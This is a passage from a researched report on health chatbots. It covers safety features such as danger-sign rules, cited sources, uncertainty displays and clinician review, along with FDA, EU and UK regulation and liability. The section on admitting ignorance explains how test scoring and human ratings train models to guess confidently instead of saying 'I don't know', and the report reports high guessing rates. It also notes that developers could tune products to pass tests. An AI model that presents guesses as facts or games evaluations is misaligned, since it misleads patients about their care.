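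Danger-sign rules are becoming more important as chatbots start to carry out tasks. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as health agents that could book appointments and renew prescriptions for simulated patients. Across 1,200 scenarios, the share of conversations that passed on triage ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. Models often carried out a request, such as booking a visit, without asking how serious the problem was. The strongest models failed on clinical safety in 1–3% of cases, but some of those failures were emergencies in which the agent left out crisis resources. A fixed rule is well suited to preventing such omissions.

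Models are also getting better at recognising danger signs. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians found fewer missed warning signs and missed referrals in replies by GPT-5.5 Instant than in replies other physicians wrote with unlimited time and internet access. The replies were to sample conversations, so the comparison doesn't show what patients would do after reading them.

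### Correcting a false premise before answering

Some questions shouldn't get a direct answer, such as a request for lymphoma treatments from someone who has only found a small bump. A product could have the model list the question's assumptions, check each one, and answer only if they all hold. In MedRedFlag, however, models often answered the mistaken question even when the researchers had listed its false assumptions for them. The product would therefore also need to withhold the requested instructions until the patient has dealt with the correction.

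For the diabetic woman with a splinter in an infected toe, that would mean a reply that begins by telling her to see someone at once and doesn't explain how to remove the splinter. She would no longer have to choose between two pieces of advice in the same answer. But if she can't get help that day, she may try to remove it anyway and do it worse without instructions.

Such a step could also interrupt people who have made no mistake. In the Reddit posts behind MedRedFlag, only about one question in 30 needed redirecting. At that rate, a checker that handled 3,000 questions and wrongly challenged 5% of the sound ones would interrupt 145 people unnecessarily to help at most 100. That may be acceptable if the challenge is a quick question, but not if it is a refusal to answer.

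Models are better at correcting a dangerous plan when the patient states it openly. With the instruction that Hua and colleagues wrote, they corrected every openly stated dangerous plan. No study has tested whether patients then change their plans.

### Vetted sources, with the passage on screen

A chatbot that searches the whole web may find a supplement shop's website as easily as a national guideline. Developers can limit its search to a chosen set of sources, such as drug labels, guidelines and systematic reviews. They can also make it attach the supporting passage to each claim and drop any claim that has none. The patient could then read the claim and the passage on the same screen instead of searching a long article for the right paragraph.

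This protects against unreliable sources and, if the matching works, unsupported claims. Some indirect evidence supports it. In SourceCheckup, sources supported answers much more often when the question came from a Mayo Clinic page than from Reddit. In the NOHARM test, retrieval tools made for clinicians had the lowest rates of potential severe harm, although those tools differ from ordinary chatbots in other ways.

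A vetted library may also contain little about rare diseases, new drugs or combinations of conditions. The chatbot then has to report that it found nothing or fall back on what it learned in training. A retrieved passage can be accurate but not apply to the patient. A guideline may support "muscle pain on statins is usually mild" word for word without accounting for the clarithromycin this patient also takes. In MedRedFlag, models corrected fewer false assumptions once they could look up medical texts.

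Users seem to want excerpts from sources. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about possible designs. The participants preferred excerpts to bare links because excerpts take less effort to check and make fabrications easier to notice. They also preferred sources to open within the conversation rather than in pop-ups. One participant said she would click on a link but probably wouldn't check it if she was in a rush.

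Warren and colleagues then tested simpler designs in an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each person saw one right or wrong answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with or without source icons or a confidence rating. The icons and ratings had only small effects on how people viewed the chatbot. These effects vanished once people learned whether the answer was right, though patients usually have to decide before then. People were sceptical of the medical answers with or without these additions. The experiment used icons instead of the excerpts that the interviewees preferred, so the more promising design remains untested.

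### Admitting ignorance

When a model doesn't know something, the safest reply is often to admit it. The way developers train and test models can discourage this. Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know", and takes away *c* points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability *p* of being right gains on average by guessing whenever

p > c / (1 + c)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, *c* is zero and guessing always improves the expected score. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing improves it only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Human ratings can have the same effect as a test without penalties, because a rater who can't check a confident answer may prefer it to an honest "I don't know". Tuning a model on such ratings trains it to guess. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically failed to convey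 their uncertainty, which led people to rely too much on wrong answers.

Current models differ widely in how often they guess. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of guesses among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A month earlier, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

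The test isn't medical, so these figures don't show how often these models guess about drugs or symptoms. The rate also covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so it isn't the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly and guesses at 59% of the rest gives about six wrong answers. One that answers 60 correctly and guesses at 11% of the rest gives about four, but leaves 36 questions unanswered. A patient might reasonably prefer either. Still, rates as low as 4% show that developers can build a leading model that seldom guesses.

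An admission of uncertainty is most useful to a patient when it names the missing fact. "I can't tell whether this is safe without knowing which antibiotic you take" gives the woman something to do next, while "I may be wrong" does not. Such an admission is close to an interview question, and it depends on the model identifying what information is missing. The chatbots in the psychiatric triage study rated their confidence as high for every emergency they missed, so they would not have admitted any uncertainty in those cases.

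### Showing uncertainty to patients

A chatbot can also show how confident it is in the answers it does give. This helps only if the confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If a model is right 90% of the time and always displays "90%", its stated confidence is accurate on average, but a patient can't use it to decide which answers to check.

Even then, patients have to understand the confidence percentage. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed took it to mean the chance that the answer was right, the proportion of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer matched its source. Some switched between meanings during the interview. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. In the same researchers' survey of 1,000 US chatbot users, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot isn't confident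 about health or medical advice.

In the most relevant experiment, displaying uncertainty didn't help. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 graduates who didn't have medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before choosing between two options. One group saw no display of uncertainty, and the others each saw one of three kinds.

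| What participants saw | Correct final answers | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No uncertainty | 65.7% | 67.4% | 55.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% | no clear change |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 64.6% | 66.9% | 31.8% |
| Uncertain words shaded in red | 64.8% | 73.0% | no clear change |

None of the displays improved accuracy, and two had side effects. Shading the uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often, although half of its answers were wrong. When a display scored each step of the reasoning, far fewer people opened a link, perhaps because the scores made it look as if someone had already checked the answer. A protection that makes people less likely to check for themselves could do more harm than good.

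The model's estimates were probably part of the problem, because such estimates are often too confident when the answer is wrong, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left them as they were. Better estimates might help, but the evidence so far doesn't show that they would. Showing too much doubt can also backfire. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which used questions from a law-school admission test, highlighting uncertain words lowered people's opinion of the model in general.

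Tentative wording is an unreliable signal too. In *But it sounded confident*, participants rated on a seven-point scale how confident each reply sounded. Whether the wording was firm or tentative, the ten accurate replies scored 4.8 to 5.8 and the five inaccurate ones 3.9 to 4.3. Participants seem to have rated a reply as confident if they found it convincing. But the exact phrase may matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while a more impersonal phrase worked less well.

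### Checking by a second system

A product can run a second check on an answer before the patient sees it, which requires no effort from the patient. Ryan and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o's answer to the young woman taking isotretinoin. GPT-4o and OpenBioLLM-70B each checked the answer, and three pharmacists checked it independently. Both models agreed with the pharmacists on 86% of the claims. The check took the pharmacists 18 minutes on average, GPT-4o 42 seconds, and OpenBioLLM-70B 33 minutes on the researchers' own set-up.

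The 86% is less impressive than it looks, because a program that approved every statement would have done just as well. The pharmacists classed 13 claims as true, three as mostly true and none as false, and both models marked everything they checked as true. The claims that weren't fully true were also the important ones. The pharmacists thought the patient should stop isotretinoin immediately, without waiting for a pregnancy test. GPT-4o's answer included advice to stop at once and also advice to stop after a positive test, and GPT-4o missed this contradiction even when the researchers asked specifically for contradictions. The answer also understated the importance of folic acid in pregnancy.

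A second, more informative test used 20 short statements about drugs, half true and half false. GPT-4o judged all 20 correctly. OpenBioLLM-70B got 19 right, wrongly rejecting the use of an antihistamine in very young children. Even a perfect score on 20 statements is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. The statements, such as "Sumatriptan is used to treat dizziness and drowsiness," were also much simpler than a chatbot's answer. Ryan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ni and colleagues in which accuracy on public health claims ranged from 66% to 90%, depending on the instructions and whether the model had relevant documents.

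An automated checker can probably remove many plainly false statements, and current models should do this better than GPT-4o did. GPT-5 found about three-quarters of the errors that experts confirmed in Cecil and Freedman's study. Checkers still have trouble catching omissions, as in DeLucia and colleagues' tests. They would do better with a list of what each kind of answer must contain. For any question about a statin and muscle pain, the list would include other medicines, dark urine and severe weakness.

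Developers already run automated checks on a very large scale, but mostly to monitor answers after users have received them. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that the share of health replies with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. It didn't publish the underlying rates, so the drop could have been, for example, from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%.

Leaving the second check to the user is less promising. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants could ask ChatGPT follow-up questions. They changed their own answer in only 3 of 47 cases, and their accuracy didn't improve.

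### Review by a clinician

A product could also have a clinician approve answers before patients see them and take responsibility for the result. In a study by Chen and colleagues, cited by Ryan and colleagues, an LLM drafted replies to 156 simulated messages from cancer patients. If the drafts had been sent unedited, 7.1% would have risked severe harm and 0.6% death, usually because they understated how urgent the problem was.

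Having clinicians review every answer would take too much time. ChatGPT has about 300 million weekly health users. If each asked one question a week and a review took five minutes, the reviews would take 25 million hours a week, or 625,000 clinicians working 40 hours each. Patients would also have to wait for a reviewer, which someone having a heart attack can't do. Many patients use a chatbot because they want an answer quickly or outside clinic hours.

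Reviewing 1% of answers would take about 6,250 clinicians, which is expensive but conceivable. The product would have to select the right answers for review. If it sent only its least confident ones, clinicians wouldn't see the mistakes it made with high confidence. It would be safer to send every answer about changing a prescription drug, every answer involving a danger sign that isn't already an emergency, and a random sample of the rest to catch mistakes outside those two groups.

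Planned reviews also don't always happen. In the AMIE study, the doctors and nurse practitioners received each patient's transcript and summary before the appointment. Brodeur and colleagues found that in 16 of the 60 surveys returned, these clinicians reported having had no chance to look at either. This happened even though the clinic was motivated and the study had only 100 patients. A reviewer who has to approve hundreds of fluent answers a day might stop reading them closely. Developers could measure this by inserting answers with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

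| Protection | Failure it addresses | Strength of evidence | What it leaves to the patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General disclaimer | Forgetting that the answer may be wrong | Weak; lower trust in some tests, no better decisions | Nearly everything |
| Interview led by the model | Facts missing from the first message | Good for diagnosis; untested for decisions | Answering accurately and acting |
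| Danger-sign rules | An emergency treated as routine | Moderate in symptom checkers, with many false alarms; untested in general chatbots | Reporting the sign and going |
| Correcting false premises | An answer built on a mistake | Weak; tested on models, not patients | Accepting the correction |
| Vetted sources with passages | Unreliable or unsupported claims | Indirect; users like the design | Reading the passage and judging whether it applies |
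| Admitting ignorance | Guesses presented as facts | Models can do it; benefit to patients untested | Finding the answer elsewhere |
| Displayed uncertainty | Too much trust in weak answers | Tested, with no gain in accuracy | Interpreting the display |
| Automated fact-checking | False statements | Promising for short claims, weak for omissions | Little, if it runs before the answer appears |
| Clinician review | Errors and omissions | Plausible; no trial in general chatbots | Waiting, then acting |

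## What regulators and courts can require

Developers can leave out any of these protections unless a law requires them. The strictest law that could apply to a health chatbot is usually medical device law, which may require a maker to show that a product is safe and effective before selling it. That law covers a chatbot only if the chatbot counts as a medical device.

### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

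In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, judges intended use from the maker's labels, advertising and other statements, and from how the maker sells the product. The same model can therefore be part of a device in one product and not in another.

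Congress excluded general wellness software, which encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease, from the definition of a medical device. In 2024 the diabetes company Dexcom began using generative AI to give personalised wellness recommendations to users of its over-the-counter glucose sensors. Dexcom told MedTech Dive that the feature didn't need FDA review.

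Congress also excluded some software that makes recommendations to health professionals from the definition of a medical device, provided they can independently review the basis for each recommendation. It made no matching exclusion for software that makes recommendations to patients. A pharmacist who reads that an antibiotic raises the level of a statin can check the claim against what she knows, but most patients can't. So the same software may be exempt when a company offers it to doctors but count as a device when the company offers it to the public.

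Even when software is a device, FDA can choose not to enforce the rules. Its policy on medical apps has long listed types of low-risk software that it leaves alone. The list includes programs that use a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and when to see a provider, a description that fits many symptom checkers.

If OpenAI's own description settles the matter, ordinary ChatGPT is probably not a medical device. OpenAI offers it for almost any task, and its terms tell users not to substitute its output for professional advice. But OpenAI also publishes the number of people who ask ChatGPT about health and promotes improvements in its medical answers, which suggests that the company expects and welcomes this use. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) reports that a 2025 viewpoint in *JAMA Internal Medicine* concluded that general-purpose models likely meet the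 device definition yet remain largely unregulated. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA doesn't currently oversee commercial chatbots.

ChatGPT's dedicated health feature is harder to classify. OpenAI says it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and explaining what a cholesterol test measures is education. But the feature can also read a patient's own records. If it uses her results and symptoms to tell her that she can wait until Monday to see a doctor, it is doing triage, regardless of how OpenAI describes it. A regulator could reasonably apply medical device law to the triage but not to the explanation.

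### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it describes.

FDA proposes to rate each function of a device by how independently it acts and, separately, by how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving information, to directing the user to do something, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports FDA's examples of low and high risk. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department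 is high risk, although both only provide information.

Telling the woman with aching legs that "statins can cause muscle pain" gives her information, while "stop taking yours tonight" directs her to act. The FDA treats the difference as a matter of degree and would judge an answer by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make the second answer less directive. The FDA would also assess whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general facts can end in instructions. It would count both missing emergencies and sending everyone to hospital as failures.

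FDA is also considering whether a function is riskier when it is meant for patients rather than professionals, because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Shekar and colleagues' experiment supports this concern, as lay readers accepted 87% of inaccurate AI answers as valid.

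Before release, a device would go through two kinds of testing, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that FDA considers this necessary because a chatbot may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test in the usual way. The first kind, benchmarking, covers ten areas, including recognising emergencies, asking follow-up questions, expressing uncertainty, giving consistent answers to reworded questions and communicating with people of different health literacy. The maker would have to test the finished product rather than the underlying model. This is sensible because Pu and colleagues found that the ChatGPT website and the API often cited different sources for the same question.

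The second kind is clinical confirmation, for which FDA lists five methods:

- running the device on real patients' past inputs;
- running it alongside live care with its outputs hidden ("shadow deployment");
- having trained actors play patients;
- having clinicians judge its handling of real cases;
- following patients in a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial.

Only a prospective study would show what ordinary patients do after reading a chatbot's answer, and the FDA doesn't expect to require one in every case. A test with trained actors wouldn't show this, because actors know which facts belong to the case, and a real patient may not realize that an antibiotic, for example, is one of them.

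After release, the maker might have to repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours this trade. It argues that a study before release tests one version of a product at one moment, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted.

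Monitoring, however, detects a failure only after it has reached patients, and a small sample can easily miss a rare one. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous and clinicians review 1,000 random answers a month, the chance that they see no dangerous answer that month is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Reviewing more of the answers about medicines and danger signs would help, but reviewers who see only the conversation still won't know what the patient did next.

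The largest gap in FDA's discussion paper is that it doesn't explain when a function counts as a medical device, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out. FDA could therefore adopt every idea in the paper without regulating the most widely used chatbots.

FDA has little precedent for authorising generative AI devices. It has authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI, but a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none uses generative AI. Innolitics counts one, a product from UpDoc that FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface around a fixed medical protocol, which may explain why the counts differ.

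### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One of the main disputes is who should be responsible for safety. Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for how their devices perform, arguing that makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Doctors and hospitals have an obvious interest in that outcome, but the argument is even stronger for consumer chatbots, because often no doctor is involved, and only the developer can see the conversations and change the product.

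The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a product on them. It warns that if requirements jump at a boundary, companies will design around it instead of reducing risk. It also opposes treating tools for patients as riskier by default. In its view, risk depends on whether anything checks the output before someone acts on it, so a tool that prepares questions for a doctor's visit is safer than one that recommends changing a dose today.

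That distinction is sound, but it supports FDA's concern as much as it weakens it, because nobody qualified checks the output when someone asks a chatbot at night and acts on the reply. A fair compromise would be to presume that patient tools carry higher risk unless the maker shows that a clinician will normally see the case before the patient acts.

Some critics want FDA to go further. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. Others doubt that FDA has the authority. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* describes lawyers' questions about FDA's power over devices that can do a doctor's job, which state licensing boards mostly regulate in the United States. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*,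 thinks the proposed testing fits existing rules but the monitoring may need new powers. She also notes that FDA has been reluctant in practice to accept monitoring in place of evidence before release.

The comment period closed on 19 October, and none of these ideas is binding. Reuter (2026) reported in November, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, that FDA plans to develop a policy. The policy could take years. Covington notes that FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the key guidance came years later.

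### Europe, the United Kingdom and the US states

Whether European and British medical device law applies also depends on the maker's intended purpose. Anil and colleagues explain that an LLM meant to inform diagnosis or treatment is likely to be a medical device, while one meant for general health information may fall outside device law but still be subject to data-protection and consumer law.

Once EU device law applies, it is stricter than US law in some ways. It has no general exclusion for software that advises doctors. An outside body must normally assess software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment before it is sold, and the requirements increase if a wrong decision could cause death. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a program that used patients' data to detect drug interactions was a device, even though it didn't act on the body. A chatbot sold in the EU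 to check whether this woman's antibiotic is safe with her statin would very probably be a device too, but a general chatbot that answers the same question might not be.

The United Kingdom still uses an older classification that lets the makers of much medical software certify it themselves. In 2022 the government announced plans to move more of this software into higher classes.

US states have mostly regulated how AI presents itself and what it may do in therapy. California prohibits developers from using wording or design features that imply that an AI holds a healthcare licence or that its advice comes from a licensed person. The rule prevents a real deception, but probably not many errors. In Landrum and colleagues' experiment, people found an "AI nurse" no more credible than ChatGPT, so removing the title would not have made them more cautious.

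| Rule | What it means for a health chatbot | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FDA discussion paper | No duties | Comments closed; no binding policy |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Usually an outside assessment before sale, if the purpose is medical | In force |
| EU AI Act, disclosure to users | Must make clear that the user is talking to an AI | In force since August 2026 |
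| EU AI Act, duties for higher-risk medical devices | Risk management and human oversight | Not yet in force |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Liability for defective software without proof of negligence | For products sold from 9 December 2026 |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations | Self-certification for much software, if the purpose is medical | In force |
| California's ban on implied licences | No false suggestion of a licensed clinician | In force since January 2026 |
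| Illinois therapy law | No therapy by AI in place of a licensed professional | In force since August 2025 |

### What an injured user must show

A user can sue after an injury whether or not the chatbot counts as a medical device. In the United States, a negligence claim requires her to show that the developer owed her reasonable care, failed to provide it and thereby caused her injury. A product liability claim focuses on defects in the product, such as a dangerous design or a missing warning. Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* cites *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a user's death that centres on the product because no doctor was involved.

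Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's text is a product, since product liability law developed around physical goods and American law protects much speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the companion service Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the app's design. By that reasoning, a user who sues might have a stronger case challenging a missing safeguard, such as a failure to ask about other medicines, than challenging a particular sentence.

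Causation is often the hardest part. In a civil case, the user generally has to show that the advice more likely than not caused the harm. If the only evidence is about groups, the chance that it did is

(risk with the advice − risk without it) / risk with the advice

Suppose a chatbot's advice delays a patient's care and raises her risk of permanent damage from 4% to 6%. If she suffers that damage, the chance that the delay caused it is 2/6, or 33%. She would probably lose a lawsuit, even though the advice increased her risk by half. The chance passes 50% only if the delay more than doubles her risk. Evidence about her own case, such as a scan showing that a clot grew during the delay, can change this estimate. The Winters suit against OpenAI may depend on evidence of that kind.

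Terms of use give developers limited protection from liability. American courts vary in how far they enforce a waiver of liability for physical injury, and a waiver usually can't bind someone who never agreed to it. A warning can defeat a claim that the company failed to warn, or reduce the damages if the user ignored it. But a warning in the terms is much weaker than one in the conversation, and Sharma and colleagues found that warnings have nearly disappeared from chatbots' replies. In the United Kingdom, businesses can't use contract terms to exclude liability for death or injury caused by their negligence. The new EU directive also bars such exclusions for defective products, and it lets courts presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

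Device regulation can make it harder for patients to sue. In the United States, the manufacturer of a device that has passed the FDA's strictest review is largely protected from claims under state law about the device's design and warnings, while manufacturers of devices cleared by the more common route usually are not. Requiring chatbots to pass the strictest review could therefore make them safer but leave patients with fewer ways to claim compensation.

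### What consumer protection law can reach

Consumer protection law applies to chatbots that aren't medical devices, and an agency can act before anyone proves an injury in court. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, meaning claims or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. A company that advertised "doctor-level accuracy" based on exam scores might have to defend that claim.

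The Commission can also act against unfair practices, which are those that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Developers can argue that users could have avoided the harm by checking the answer. That argument is weakest for omissions, which lay users can rarely detect. But a chatbot's benefits also count, and they could be large for people with no doctor. Consumer law is therefore better suited to stopping false claims and specific dangerous designs than to setting a general standard of medical accuracy.

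### Requiring trials with lay users

Bean and colleagues recommend testing chatbots with human users before developers deploy them for healthcare. A regulator could require a trial like Oxford's for each new chatbot. The main outcome would be the share of participants who choose the right level of care, with missed emergencies counted separately so that good results on colds couldn't hide them. The trial should also include cases where the patient must think of a missing fact, like the antibiotic.

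Such a trial needn't be very large. In the Oxford trial, people chose the right level of care 43% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 48%, a trial needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.43 × 0.57 + 0.48 × 0.52) / 0.05² ≈ 1,550

answers in each group. With two cases per person, that means about 1,550 people in total, and somewhat more because one person's two answers aren't independent. At the £2.25 that Oxford's participants received, payments would come to about £3,500. Writing the cases and agreeing on the right answers would cost far more, but a large developer could easily afford it.

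Frequent updates are a bigger obstacle. By the time the Oxford team published its results, developers had replaced the models it had tested. Rerunning a benchmark after each update would be faster, but benchmarks didn't predict how well users did. A standing panel would be better. If 500 new people took part each week and each worked through two cases, the weekly score would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. That would be enough to detect a serious decline within a week or two, but not a small one. An independent body would have to keep the cases secret and replace them regularly, or developers could tune their products to pass.

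A mandatory trial also delays improvements. Suppose a trial takes four weeks, and an update has a probability *q* of being worse than the current version. If a bad update does as much harm each week as a good one prevents, and would otherwise go unnoticed for *T* weeks, waiting is worthwhile when

q × T > (1 − q) × 4

If one update in ten is worse, *T* has to exceed 36 weeks. That is a long time for a fault that affects many users, but not for one that causes rare injuries, which are seldom discovered. A developer could avoid some of the delay by releasing minor updates to a small share of users while testing them on the panel, and holding back only major changes.

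How much a delay for testing harms patients depends on what they can use in the meantime. If the previous version stays available, a few weeks' delay probably does little harm. If developers had to refuse health questions until they passed testing, people who can't afford a doctor would lose more. They could go back to a search engine, which served the Oxford participants about as well as a chatbot for choosing care, but it can't put their lab report into plain words. Some people would switch to downloadable models that no regulator can withdraw.

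Current US law would let FDA require such trials only for devices, so requiring them for every chatbot would probably take an act of Congress. It would be easier to start with products that companies market for health or connect to medical records. But if the rule depended on the health label, developers would have a reason to drop the label and answer the same questions in ordinary chat. Early testers of ChatGPT's separate health space already had most of their health conversations in ordinary chat.
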